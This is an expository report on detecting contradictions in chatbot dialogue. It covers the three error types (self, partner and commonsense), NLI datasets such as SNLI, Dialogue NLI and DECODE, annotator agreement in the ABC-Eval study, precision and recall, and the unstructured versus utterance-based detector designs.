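# Detecting contradictions in dialogue: a chatbot against itself, its partner and common sense

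## What it means to contradict in a conversation

Contradiction detection in dialogue is the task of deciding whether a chatbot's newest message conflicts with its own earlier messages, with what the other person has written, or with things almost everyone knows. Researchers label these as three separate errors, and a short invented conversation about pets contains all three.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has never owned a dog, only cats, and the bot replies that it has a beagle named Biscuit. When she later asks what Biscuit eats, the bot answers, "I don't have a dog." This is a self-contradiction, because the answer conflicts with the bot's own earlier statement. A few messages later, the bot asks, "How old is your dog?" This is a partner contradiction, because the question conflicts with what the other speaker, or partner, has said. The bot then remarks that puppies hatch from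 eggs in spring. Researchers call this a commonsense contradiction, because the remark conflicts with shared knowledge rather than with anything either speaker has said.

The evidence for each error is in a different place. For the denial about Biscuit, it is an earlier message by the bot, and for the question about the user's dog, it is an earlier message by the user. Both messages are in the transcript. Researchers call one message by one speaker an utterance, or a turn, and everything before the utterance under judgement the dialogue history. Nothing in the dialogue history contradicts the hatching puppies, so the evidence has to come from outside it, from a person or a system that already knows how mammals reproduce.

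Asking the dog's age assumes that the user has a dog without stating it, so a checker that looks for pairs of conflicting statements may overlook the question.

Real chatbots contradict themselves in much the same way. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), the study behind the ABC-Eval dataset, includes a conversation with Blender2. Blender2 is an open-domain chatbot, one that talks about whatever the user brings up instead of completing a fixed task such as booking a table. When the user mentioned a gathering with church friends, Blender2 answered that it hadn't been to church in a long time. In its next message, it wrote that it didn't think it had ever been to a service. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, call such moments jarring and argue that they make users lose trust in the bot.

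Newer systems also contradict themselves, though less obviously. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes self-contradiction in its list of seven ways assistants fail over several turns. In the version it describes, the assistant makes a correct claim, then later undercuts it by changing a qualifier or reframing the point.

On a strict logical standard, two sentences contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. The messages in the church example do not meet this standard, because someone who has never been to church has also not been in a long time. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) found the strict standard too narrow to be useful and instead counted pairs that are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. One of their examples is "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Each could have sold the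 other a boat, but hardly any reader takes the pair that way. The looser standard matches how people talk, but it leaves borderline cases to judgement, and careful readers can disagree about them.

### Natural language inference

Work on automatic detection usually starts from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. A neutral label means that the first text leaves the truth of the second open.

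*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents 570,152 labelled sentence pairs. Most came from crowd workers who were shown a photo's caption, without the photo, and asked to write new captions. The instructions use the example "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that caption, "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so its label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false, so its label is contradiction.

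The couch sentence contains no "not" or other explicit denial, so a reader has to know that dogs cannot run through a field and sit on a couch at once. De Marneffe and colleagues give a harder case, in which one text reports that police defused some rockets at a plant where about 100 people were working, and the other reports that 100 people were injured. Even a check against the transcript therefore requires background knowledge, because the transcript contains the two statements but not the fact that they cannot both be true. With the hatching puppies, one of the two statements also has to come from background knowledge.

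People agree on these labels fairly well. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements for each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five matched for 98% of the pairs, and all five matched for 58%.

That agreement depends on both sentences being about the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" conflict only if they describe the same boat, and nothing in the sentences shows whether they do. Bowman and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by tying both sentences of a pair to a single photo. A conversation has no photo, so the reader has to work out from context whether two remarks concern the same boat. The same problem arises in *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking dialogue one claim at a time. In its example, one claim places a chatbot's brother out of town and another places him in the city. The claims alone could describe two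 brothers, and only the surrounding conversation makes it clear that there is one.

### What makes dialogue harder than pairs of sentences

People leave words out when they talk, and chatbots trained on human conversation do the same. *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a bot names Johnny Cash as its favourite singer and adds that it never got to see him play. The user wishes they could go to one of his concerts, and the bot replies, "I have not been since last year though." Read alone, the reply contradicts nothing because it doesn't say where the bot has not been. Once the missing words "to Johnny Cash's concert" are restored, it implies that the bot went last year, which contradicts its earlier statement.

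Jin and colleagues found that 58.4% of the bot utterances they examined from a contradiction test set were incomplete without their context. Of all the utterances examined, 42.6% contained pronouns or similar stand-ins, 27.7% contained ellipsis (the omission of words the listener can fill in), and some contained both.

Sometimes a contradiction depends on the other speaker's question. In an example from *CDCONV*, a benchmark of Chinese conversations, a user asks which animals the bot likes. The bot answers "Dogs, cats" and two messages later says that it dislikes cats. Without the question, "Dogs, cats" is just a list, so a detector that reads only the bot's messages has little evidence of a contradiction.

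Whether two statements contradict each other also depends on who said them. "I have a dog" from the user and "I don't have a dog" from the bot look contradictory but are compatible, because "I" refers to someone different each time. Conversely, the user's "my cat" and the bot's "your cat" are the same animal. People keep track of this easily, but automated systems have got it wrong. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 to look for errors in real conversations. In one, the user remarked that life was opening up again after the pandemic, and the bot then asked how long the pandemic would take to end completely. ChatGPT-3.5 attributed the user's remark to the bot and reported a self-contradiction. Such confusion accounted for only about 4% of the mistakes they catalogued, but several of the nine behaviours they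 tested, such as empathy, hardly depend on remembering who said what.

The hardest cases may be those in which someone has a good reason to say something new, such as having changed their mind or learned something. De Marneffe and colleagues noticed this in news reports, where many conflicts arise because a death toll rises as more information comes in. A chatbot that recommends one laptop, then recommends another after hearing the user's budget, has responded correctly to new information.

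Researchers disagree about when a change of position counts as a contradiction. Tang and colleagues accept a change if the assistant openly acknowledges it. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, forbids a model to replace one product recommendation with a totally different one "without cause", but its rules about historical dates include no such exception. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024) is stricter about opinions, counting changes in attitude as self-contradictions alongside factual conflicts. Requiring the assistant to acknowledge the change seems the most sensible approach, since it also allows an assistant to correct a wrong date. However, a detector must then be able to recognise these acknowledgements.

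Some statements that seem to conflict are compatible. A speaker can say "I have a beagle" and later "I have a parrot" because a person can own both, but giving Biscuit's age as three and later as nine is a contradiction. The evaluation method in *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) accounts for this by marking whether each stated property allows several values at once or only one. It also filters out legitimate revisions before counting contradictions.

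Users' circumstances also change, often unannounced. Suppose the cat owner from the invented conversation writes an hour later that she is tired because her new puppy kept her up all night. She never takes back her earlier statement that she doesn't own a dog. *STALE* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, calls this an implicit conflict, in which a new remark makes an earlier belief invalid without anyone explicitly negating or correcting it. "How old is your dog?" is now a reasonable question, but a detector that compared it only with the user's first message would wrongly flag it as a contradiction.

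### Scoring a detector

In this field, a detector is any automated method that decides whether a response contains a given error. One kind is a classifier, which researchers train on labelled examples to give one fixed kind of answer, such as a probability of contradiction. Another is an LLM judge, a general-purpose large language model that reads the dialogue and a written description of the error, then gives a verdict. According to Tang and colleagues, developers now use judges to score training data and to help decide whether a model is ready for release.

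Whatever kind of detector they use, researchers compare its output with labels from human annotators. Suppose annotators find self-contradictions in 10 of a bot's 100 responses, and a detector flags 12 responses, including 6 of those 10.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged responses that are real errors: 6 out of 12, or 50%.
- **Recall** is the share of real errors that the detector flagged: 6 out of 10, or 60%.
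- **F1+** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55%. The plus sign means that the score concerns the responses that contain the error. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so a detector can't make up for terrible precision with perfect recall.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all 100 verdicts that are right. The detector caught 6 errors and correctly left 84 clean responses alone, which gives 90%.

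The 90% accuracy is unimpressive because a "detector" that never flags anything also reaches it. Such a detector is right about all 90 clean responses but finds none of the errors, so its recall and F1+ are both zero.

While building DECODE, a dataset for detecting self-contradiction, Nie and colleagues collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots. Of the 8,933 utterances in them, 381 were contradictions, so a detector that always answered "no contradiction" would be 95.73% accurate.

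One way to avoid this problem is to test on equal numbers of contradictory and clean examples, so that always answering "no" scores only 50%. This makes accuracy meaningful but inflates precision. Jin and colleagues ran one detector on two versions of a test set, both with the same 453 contradictory examples. The first version had 453 clean examples and the second had 1,436. Recall was 70.6% on both because the contradictory examples were the same. Precision fell from 89.4% to 73.2% because the detector had about three times as many clean examples to flag by mistake. Even the second version was about 24% contradictions, compared with roughly 4% in Nie and colleagues' raw conversations, so a larger share of the detector's flags would probably be false alarms in ordinary chat.

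## How the three errors were defined, told apart and counted

Precision, recall and F1+ all compare a detector with human labels, so they mean little unless people can apply the labels consistently. If two careful readers disagree about whether a reply is a self-contradiction, any answer the detector gives will be wrong according to one of them. The main test of the three labels is the ABC-Eval study, which adapted many of its definitions from an older list of chatbot errors compiled in Japan.

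### An earlier list of errors

In 2015, Ryuichiro Higashinaka and others published two lists of chatbot errors, one derived from theories of human conversation and the other from more than 1,500 comments in which researchers described what a bot had done wrong. Each list had a single category for contradiction and another for common sense. In *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021) merged the two lists and split contradiction according to whether the bot contradicts itself or its partner.

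In one example of self-contradiction, a bot says that it has just joined a company in Nagoya, but when the user asks what kind of job it is, the bot answers that it is a housewife. In an example of a bot contradicting its partner, a user says they like the Central League, one of Japan's two baseball leagues, and the bot replies, "Oh, you don't like central league." The example of missing common sense is a bot that calls heat stroke good.

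The merged taxonomy sorts 17 error types into four levels, according to what a reader must consider to see the problem: the utterance alone, the message it answers, the wider conversation, or society outside it. Both types of contradiction are conversation-level errors, and lack of common sense is a society-level error.

To test the taxonomy, Higashinaka and colleagues had two experts and ten crowd workers label 599 faulty utterances by Japanese chatbots. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The experts reached 0.567 and the crowd workers 0.488, both clearly better than with either older list. However, these scores are weak evidence of agreement on the three errors here, because self-contradiction, partner contradiction and lack of common sense each made up 2.5% or less of the errors for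 each of the three bots tested. The scores mostly reflect agreement about more common problems, such as ignored questions and remarks with no clear purpose.

### The ABC-Eval study

Finch and colleagues wanted to measure specific chatbot behaviours more reliably than by the usual method of having people rate qualities such as consistency from 1 to 5. They wrote 16 yes/no labels and had annotators check every bot response against each one. A response can therefore have several errors or none. Some labels describe good behaviour, such as responding appropriately to someone's emotions.

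The conversations came from 46 undergraduates, who chatted with four bots about whatever they liked. Each conversation lasted at least 30 turns, and there were 100 per bot, 400 in all. The first bot was Blender2, the bot that contradicted itself about having been to church. BART-FiD-RAG looks up background knowledge before it replies. Emora had achieved the highest final score in Amazon's Alexa Prize chatbot competition. Blender-Decode generates several replies and sends the one that a classifier rates least self-contradictory.

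In an early pilot, annotators had to keep four to nine labels in mind at once, and their agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They complained that there was too much to remember, so Finch and colleagues divided the work into smaller tasks. Among annotators with graduate-level education, alpha rose from 0.39 in the first pilot to 0.50 in the second, although the conversations also changed.

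The final version has eight tasks, each with one to four labels. Self-contradiction and partner contradiction share a task with redundancy, the label for needless repetition, so annotators deciding whether a reply contradicts the bot or the user see both options together. Commonsense contradiction has its own task. Annotators doing that task aren't offered the other two contradiction labels, so they have no reason to pass over a case because another label might fit.

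Before starting a task, annotators worked through three practice conversations written to include difficult cases. After each one, they saw their mistakes and explanations of the right answers. To qualify for either contradiction task, they could make mistakes on at most two turns of the last conversation. Too few workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed the training, so the study used experienced annotators from the company SurgeHQ.

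### Where the definitions overlap

ABC-Eval's basic definitions are one sentence each, which leaves many cases open. Finch, Paek and Choi give much longer definitions in the appendix to their study of ChatGPT-3.5. They adapted these from the human annotators' instructions, rewording what the model seemed to misunderstand, so the text differs somewhat from what the annotators used. Still, the longer definitions show where the labels are likely to overlap.

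Self-contradiction and partner contradiction are easy to tell apart. The definition of self-contradiction explicitly excludes contradicting the other speaker. The definition of partner contradiction excludes differences of opinion or circumstance, so a bot that hates camping doesn't contradict a user who loves it.

It is less clear whether to count an error when the bot contradicts something the user said about the world. Suppose a user mentions that the local pool closes at six, and the bot later suggests going for a swim there at eight. Higashinaka and colleagues would count this, because their definition covers contradicting anything the partner has said. The longer ABC-Eval definition first requires the bot to be saying something about the user, which would exclude the pool example, but it also covers anything that makes the bot seem to have forgotten what the user said, so the example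 would count after all.

Most of the overlap comes from the commonsense label. Annotators should apply it if a vast majority of people would agree that a response makes no sense for one of four reasons:

- It contradicts common knowledge.
- It makes unfounded assumptions.
- It is highly illogical or self-contradictory.
- It asks a question whose answer is already obvious.

Only the first of these is clearly separate from the other two errors. A self-contradictory response could also be labelled a self-contradiction. An unfounded assumption about the user can be a partner contradiction, because that definition includes assumptions the bot could not possibly know to be true. The definition also includes questions about the user that the user has already answered.

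One question in the ABC-Eval data fits three error labels. A user said, "I have a younger brother," and after a little more talk about him, the bot asked whether the user was older than their brother. The question contains no false statement, but it counts as a partner contradiction because the user had already given the answer. It also counts as redundancy, which includes asking for information someone has already shared. The commonsense label fits as well, because anyone with a younger brother is obviously older than him. Higashinaka and colleagues treat repeated questions as repetition, which seems closer to what most people would call them.

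In another conversation, a user had no trip planned but thought they might go somewhere soon. The bot answered, "I'm sure you will! You'll love it! Have a wonderful trip!" Finch, Paek and Choi present this as a failure of common sense that ChatGPT-3.5 missed, because nobody wishes people a good trip when none is planned. It could equally be a partner contradiction, since the bot seems to have misremembered what the user said. A generous reader might see no error and take the good wishes as meant for whatever trip the user eventually plans.

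A third bot said it had not heard of the singer Doja Cat. When the user recommended her album *Planet Her*, the bot replied that the album was amazing and had a distinct sound. This counts as a self-contradiction because the definition includes statements that are extremely implausible given what the bot has already said. But recognizing the problem requires knowing that people don't normally have opinions about music they have never heard, so an annotator working on the commonsense task could reasonably flag the reply too.

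One way to separate such cases is by whether the evidence is in the bot's messages, in the user's, or outside the transcript. This would make the album a self-contradiction and the trip a partner contradiction. ABC-Eval has no such rule and doesn't strictly need one, because its labels are independent and a response can have more than one.

The overlap matters more when a system has to choose one error type. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) tests error detectors on three datasets, including ABC-Eval, and defines the task as finding the error type of the bot's last message. A detector that called the good wishes a partner contradiction would be marked wrong if the dataset labelled them a commonsense error, even though both answers are defensible.

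*Soda-Eval* (2024) began with a close reading of 100 dialogues from SODA, a large collection of conversations written by a language model. Of these, 19% contained a contradiction or a commonsense error, including 6% that contained both. If these figures are typical, about a third of dialogues with either error have both.

Later researchers have mostly merged self-contradictions and partner contradictions, even though these are the easiest labels to separate. The two errors were equally common in the SODA dialogues, but *Soda-Eval* has a single coherence category for responses that contradict or ignore earlier information. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) adapted ABC-Eval's labels to eight newer chatbots and also used one "incoherent" label for contradictions and remarks that don't follow from the conversation. Both papers kept common sense separate, but their labels don't show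 whether a newer bot forgets its own statements or the user's.

### How well annotators agree

Two people independently labelled 108 of the ABC-Eval conversations, which contain 1,634 bot responses. They agreed on whether the bot had contradicted itself in 93.1% of the responses, but nearly all of that agreement was on responses with no self-contradiction.

Finch, Paek and Choi therefore also calculated F1+, treating one annotator's labels as the truth and the other's as a detector's output. The approximate counts in this table are derived from their published figures.

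| Label | Both annotators flagged | Only one flagged | F1+ between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 45 responses | 113 responses | 44.3% |
| Partner contradiction | 74 responses | 155 responses | 48.8% |
| Commonsense contradiction | 185 responses | 296 responses | 55.6% |

For every self-contradiction that both annotators flagged, about two and a half were flagged by only one. The annotators were trained and had passed a test on the same task, so carelessness is probably not the only cause of the disagreement. The overlap between labels and the looser standard of contradiction may explain some of it.

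Annotators find the three labels about equally difficult, with an alpha between 0.40 and 0.45 for each after correcting for chance agreement. Without that correction, commonsense contradiction appears to be the easiest to agree on, mostly because it is the most common. Two people who each flag a fifth of all responses will fairly often flag the same ones by chance.

Agreement between annotators is a more realistic target for detectors than 100%. A detector with an F1+ of 44% on self-contradiction would agree with an annotator about as well as another annotator does. ChatGPT-3.5 scored below the human figure on all three labels.

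### Whether the labels measure different things

Two labels with overlapping definitions can still give researchers different information about a chatbot. Finch and colleagues tested this in several ways, first by checking whether each label predicts how much people like a conversation. The students had rated every conversation from 1 to 5 and chosen the better of each pair. Other people applied the labels, so a student's general annoyance with a bot could not influence both the students' judgments and the labels.

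Commonsense contradiction was one of the strongest predictors of quality. Self-contradiction, partner contradiction and redundancy were also substantially related to quality. How well a bot displayed knowledge was a poor predictor overall, so users seem to have cared more about whether it made sense than how well informed it was.

Finch and colleagues next tested whether each label adds information that the others don't. They put the labels into a single statistical model that predicted quality, then removed them one at a time, starting with those whose removal worsened the predictions least. If two labels carried the same information, removing one would have little effect. They single out seven labels as especially distinct, including self-contradiction and commonsense contradiction, even though the definitions of these two overlap.

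Partner contradiction is not among those seven, possibly because its definition includes re-asked questions, which the redundancy label already covers. Another possible reason is that a bot that forgets what the user said may also ignore their messages or show little empathy, and both of these have their own labels. The study doesn't test either explanation.

Finally, Finch and colleagues tested whether the rate of each error differed significantly between bots, at the 0.05 level. They compared all six pairs of the four bots, using 32 conversations per bot. Self-contradiction rates differed significantly in five pairs, commonsense contradiction rates in two, and partner contradiction rates in one. Ratings of each conversation's consistency, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed significantly in two pairs.

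The result for partner contradiction is weak. Even if all four bots were identical, six tests at this level would produce 0.3 false differences on average, so a single difference is weak evidence that the bots differ. At the stricter level of 0.01, that difference is no longer significant, while five pairs of bots still differ significantly in self-contradiction. However, Finch and colleagues point out that the four bots may have similar rates of partner contradiction by coincidence, in which case the label could be better at distinguishing other bots.

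The choice of bots may also have helped the self-contradiction label. Blender-Decode had a filter against its own contradictions, and none of the four bots had a comparable filter against forgetting what the user said. The evidence that partner contradiction measures something distinct is clearly the weakest of the three. Finch and colleagues still kept it in their final set of labels, which seems reasonable, since a developer would use different fixes for a bot that forgets what the user said and one that forgets what it said itself.

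### How often the 2021 chatbots made these errors

Commonsense contradictions appeared in about 15–20% of the bots' responses. Self-contradictions, partner contradictions and redundancies appeared in about 5% overall. This apparently means 5% each, because in the 108 conversations with two annotators the rates were about 6%, 9% and 8% respectively. A 30-turn conversation contains about 15 bot responses, so a typical user would have seen two or three commonsense errors per conversation, and a self-contradiction or partner contradiction in most conversations. Adding the percentages would overstate the share of bad responses, because one response can have several errors.

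Higashinaka and colleagues found a very different mix of errors in a Japanese version of BlenderBot, a close relative of two of the ABC-Eval bots. Self-contradictions made up 27% of its errors and partner contradictions 8%, but lack of common sense only 1.4%. The researchers examined just ten conversations, and only responses that had disrupted the conversation or might have. Their definitions probably matter too. Their commonsense category is for claims that most people would reject, and its definition doesn't mention unfounded assumptions or obvious questions. A separate category for clearly wrong information accounted for 30% of the bot's errors.

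ABC-Eval also has a separate label for wrong facts, which covers encyclopedic or expert knowledge. This is hard to separate from common knowledge. When one bot called a student's dormitory the largest in Chicago, ChatGPT-3.5 reported a commonsense contradiction. Finch, Paek and Choi counted that report as a mistake because hardly anyone knows how big Chicago's dormitories are. Higashinaka and colleagues give the claim that Bob Dylan was in the Beatles as an example of wrong information, but its classification is more debatable. Comparing commonsense error rates between studies is therefore risky unless they use the same definition.

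### Newer models, and people

Finch and colleagues chose their bots in October 2021, and language models have improved a lot since then. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*. They also compare these with how often people make similar errors, which ABC-Eval does not do.

One study took 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates. For each one, it gave a language model the previous 30 turns, a summary of what came before and a description of the participants, and had the model write the next 30 turns for every speaker. Another model, o4-mini, then looked for ten kinds of inconsistent or uncooperative behaviour in both the real and the simulated continuations. Three of these kinds resemble the three errors in this report. "Logical contradiction" is close to self-contradiction,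 and "misunderstanding" is close to partner contradiction. "Factual inaccuracy" is a looser match for commonsense contradiction because it also covers specialist facts.

People averaged 0.17 logical contradictions per 30 turns, or roughly one self-contradiction every 180 turns, along with 0.27 misunderstandings and 0.14 factual inaccuracies per 30 turns. The self-contradiction rate depended heavily on the setting: it was 0.64 per 30 turns in meetings about designing a new product, perhaps because the participants were still making up their minds, and 0.02 in one set of government meetings.

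GPT-4.1 made one factual inaccuracy and no logical contradictions or misunderstandings across 300 continuations (9,000 turns) when it wrote one turn at a time with no special instructions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 gave broadly similar results.

The models could produce inconsistency when asked. Kamoi and colleagues also described the ten behaviours to the models and told them to include each about as often as the people in the conversation did. GPT-4.1's conversations became far too inconsistent, scoring 1.3 out of 10 for consistency, compared with 8.2 under the plain instructions and 5.2 for the real conversations.

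People who talk to chatbots contradict themselves too. In 25 long conversations shared online by users, Kamoi and colleagues found that users made an average of 0.52 contradictions and 0.48 misunderstandings per 30 turns. About half of those turns were the user's, so roughly one user message in 30 contained a contradiction. This is not far below the rate for the 2021 bots, although the sample is tiny and a model assigned the labels. A detector that assumes the user is always consistent could blame the bot for the user's mistake.

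These numbers are best treated as rough. In a check on 36 conversations, five people found an average of 6 logical contradictions and o4-mini found 4. The totals were similar, but the correlation between o4-mini's counts for individual conversations and the people's was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. The people hardly agreed with each other either, with correlations of 0.21 for contradictions and almost zero for misunderstandings. Both errors were so rare in the sample that a few disputed cases could change these figures a lot.

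The simulation is also easier than a real chat because a model that writes everyone's lines never has to deal with a user who misremembers something or abruptly changes the subject. Kamoi and colleagues did not label the chatbots' side of the 25 shared conversations, so their study doesn't show how often current chatbots contradict themselves when talking to real people. The o4-mini model may also have missed subtle contradictions. Still, the results suggest that blatant ones, like a housewife with a new job at a company, are now rare.

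Rarer errors are harder to detect with good precision. Suppose a chatbot contradicts itself as rarely as the people in these meetings, about once every 180 turns. A detector that catches every contradiction but wrongly flags 1% of clean turns would raise nearly two false alarms for each real error, so its precision would be about 36%.

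## Detecting self-contradiction by comparing pairs of utterances

Researchers developed most purpose-built detectors of self-contradiction between 2018 and 2022, before these newer models, for chatbots that contradicted themselves fairly often. The detectors usually take two of the bot's utterances and use a natural language inference model to classify whether they conflict. Models trained on photo captions did this badly, so researchers put much of their effort into finding better training examples.

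### Learning from persona facts

Welleck, Weston and colleagues built the Dialogue NLI dataset from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between crowd workers (*Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, 2018). Each worker played a character with a persona, a description of a few sentences such as "I have a pet dog."

Workers summarised each of 10,832 persona sentences as a triple of subject, relation and object. A sentence about having a dog, for example, became (I, have_pet, dog). A program then assigned the triples to lines of dialogue. A line received the dog triple if its speaker's persona included the dog sentence and the line either contained the word "dog" or closely resembled that sentence.

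Simple rules turned the triples into labelled pairs. Two sentences with the same triple entail each other. Sentences about unrelated facts, such as owning a car and having pets, are neutral, as is a greeting paired with any persona sentence. A contradiction comes from changing one part of a triple: the relation (liking or disliking cooking), the object (being short or tall) or a number (three sisters or four). This produced 310,110 training pairs, about a third of them contradictions.

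The rules mislabel many pairs. Welleck and colleagues had three people check each of the 16,500 test pairs, and kept a pair only if at least two of them agreed with its automatic label. A quarter of the pairs failed this check, as did about a third of the contradictions made by changing the object. One rule treats any two different previous professions as a contradiction, though many people have had more than one. The training pairs did not go through this check, so they presumably contain similar mistakes.

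Even so, a model called InferSent classified 90.0% of the checked test pairs correctly after training on Dialogue NLI, compared with only 47.0% after training on Bowman and colleagues' captions. Always guessing the most common label would score 35.0%.

The bigger limitation is that persona facts cover only part of what people say. The relations describe things like jobs, family, pets, possessions and favourite foods. None of them records when someone last went to church, so Blender2's contradiction doesn't clearly fit the scheme. The rules also treat a line without a triple as neutral towards every persona sentence, so a model gets no examples of such a line contradicting anything. And nearly every pair includes a persona sentence, whereas a detector for ordinary chat has to compare one message with another.

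### Writing contradictions on purpose

Nie and colleagues wanted DECODE to include contradictions of any kind. They gave crowd workers the beginnings of human conversations from four existing collections and asked them to add one or two messages so that the last speaker contradicted themselves. The workers also marked the earlier messages that the ending contradicted.

In one example, a speaker calls a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver disgusting, then says it sounds delicious. In another, someone hopes that a group of old friends will stay in touch, then advises one of them to forget the others and get on with life. The second would be hard to express as a contradiction between two persona facts.

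To take part, workers had to judge five practice dialogues correctly. Each could contribute at most 20 examples, so that no one's writing habits would dominate the data. Three other workers then checked some of the endings. All three saw a contradiction in only about 65% of them, even though the writers had contradicted themselves on purpose.

Nie and colleagues collected 17,713 contradictory dialogues and added an equal number of ordinary ones from the same sources. They used 27,184 dialogues for training, 4,026 for development and 4,216 for testing. The development and test sets include only contradictions that all three checkers recognised. The labels are therefore trustworthy, but the task is easier than real annotation, where two trained people often disagree about the same reply.

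Contradictions invented by paid writers might differ from those chatbots make, so Nie and colleagues also built a test set from human–bot conversations. Workers talked to a range of chatbots and marked any message in which the bot contradicted itself. In some conversations, they had instructions to goad the bot into doing so. The set contains 764 dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction by the bot. Three more people verified every label.

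### Reading everything at once or one pair at a time

Nie and colleagues compared two detector designs. For both, they took a pre-trained language model, such as RoBERTa, and trained it further to estimate the probability that the second of two texts contradicts the first. Below, *f* is this model, *uₙ* is the message being judged, and *u₀* to *uₙ₋₁* are the messages before it.

The **unstructured** design joins all the earlier messages from both speakers into one long text, with markers to show who wrote what:

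*P* = *f*([*u₀*, *u₁*, …, *uₙ₋₁*], *uₙ*)

The **utterance-based** design compares the new message with one earlier message at a time and keeps the highest probability:

*P* = max { *f*(*uᵢ*, *uₙ*) : *uᵢ* ∈ *S* }

Here *S* is the set of earlier messages by the same speaker. By default, both designs report a contradiction when *P* is above 0.5. The utterance-based design can also list, as evidence, every earlier message whose own score passes a threshold.

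Taking the maximum makes sense because a single conflict is enough to make a message contradictory. But each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose *f* gives 1% of harmless pairs a score above 0.5. In a 30-turn conversation, the detector compares the bot's last message with its 14 earlier ones. If the errors are independent, a harmless last message has a 13% chance of setting off the detector.

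### The church conversation, pair by pair

The appendix to Finch and colleagues' study contains the first 12 messages of the conversation in which Blender2 talked about church. In the message to judge, the bot says it doesn't think it has ever been to a church service. The bot had sent four messages before that one, so there are four pairs to compare. The probabilities in this table are made up to illustrate the method.

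| Earlier message by Blender2 | Illustrative probability of contradiction |
|---|---|
| Greets the user and asks how they are | 0.01 |
| Is doing well and asks about the weather | 0.01 |
| Is thinking of going to the beach at the weekend | 0.03 |
| Hasn't been to church in a long time | 0.88 |

The maximum is 0.88, which is above 0.5, so the detector reports a contradiction and gives the fourth message as evidence. If the detector had used the average instead, it would have missed the contradiction, because the three irrelevant messages lower the average to 0.23.

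The result depends entirely on the last row. The two messages in it are logically compatible, so a model that had learned the strict standard of contradiction might reasonably give the pair 0.3, and none of the other pairs could make up for that. The training examples therefore matter at least as much as the formula.

The user's messages don't appear in the table. Just before the bot's denial, the user mentioned going to church for many years, since they were very young. A model that mixed up the speakers could classify this as contradicting the bot's "never". The utterance-based design rules out that error because it never compares the user's messages with the bot's.

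### Accuracy on invented and real contradictions

This table shows RoBERTa's accuracy by design and training data. Always answering "no contradiction" would score 50% on both test sets.

| Training data | Unstructured, human-written test | Unstructured, human–bot test | Utterance-based, human-written test | Utterance-based, human–bot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 96.9% | 70.0% | 93.2% | 84.7% |
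| Dialogue NLI | 57.2% | 60.3% | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| ANLI-R3 | 82.2% | 59.7% | 81.6% | 70.5% |
| All of these plus SNLI and MNLI | 97.5% | 77.1% | 94.2% | 83.6% |

SNLI is Bowman and colleagues' dataset, and MNLI and ANLI-R3 are later NLI collections. DECODE was clearly better training data than Dialogue NLI or ANLI-R3. The utterance-based design scored about 17 percentage points higher on the human-written test and 9 points higher on the human–bot test when trained on DECODE than when trained on Dialogue NLI. Adding all the other data to DECODE made little difference to this design, but it improved the unstructured design's results on the human–bot test.

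When trained on DECODE, the unstructured detector makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the pairwise detector on human-written contradictions, but about twice as many on contradictions written by bots.

Nie and colleagues found a likely reason by taking contradictory dialogues from the human-written test and removing the earlier messages that the ending contradicted. In the sprouts dialogue, this leaves a speaker who thinks sprouts and liver sound delicious and has said nothing to the contrary. The right answer for every edited dialogue is "no contradiction", but the unstructured detector got only 34.4% of them right, compared with 78.4% for the utterance-based detector.

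So the unstructured detector can't have been relying only on the conflict between messages. Nie and colleagues conclude that it had learned superficial patterns in the training data. These patterns probably arose because crowd workers wrote DECODE's contradictory endings on request, while its non-contradictory dialogues came straight from existing conversations. A detector can exploit any difference in style between the two, such as an unusually emphatic last message. Chatbots don't write like crowd workers trying to contradict themselves, so those differences don't help it on the human–bot test.

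Most of the utterance-based design's advantage seems to come from comparing the latest message with one earlier message at a time, rather than from ignoring the other speaker. When Nie and colleagues gave the unstructured detector only the last speaker's messages, its accuracy on the human–bot test rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, which closes about a fifth of the gap between the two designs.

However, the human–bot test may exaggerate that benefit. Jin and colleagues later noticed that around a third of its dialogues without contradictions contain only one message by the bot. These dialogues make up about a sixth of the whole test, and the utterance-based detector can hardly raise a false alarm on them because it has nothing to compare.

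A different measurement still suggests that the utterance-based design has a real advantage. Nie and colleagues ran both detectors on every bot message in the original conversations. The utterance-based design found 74.3% of the contradictions, compared with 50.1% for the unstructured one. Very short clean dialogues can't affect these figures, because recall depends only on the messages that are contradictions.

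Precision was poor for both designs, at 23.9% for the utterance-based detector and 17.1% for the unstructured one. The utterance-based detector found about 283 of the 381 contradictions but also raised about 900 false alarms. That many may be tolerable when a bot can send a different reply, as Blender-Decode does with this kind of detector, but would make the detector a bad way to measure how often a bot contradicts itself.

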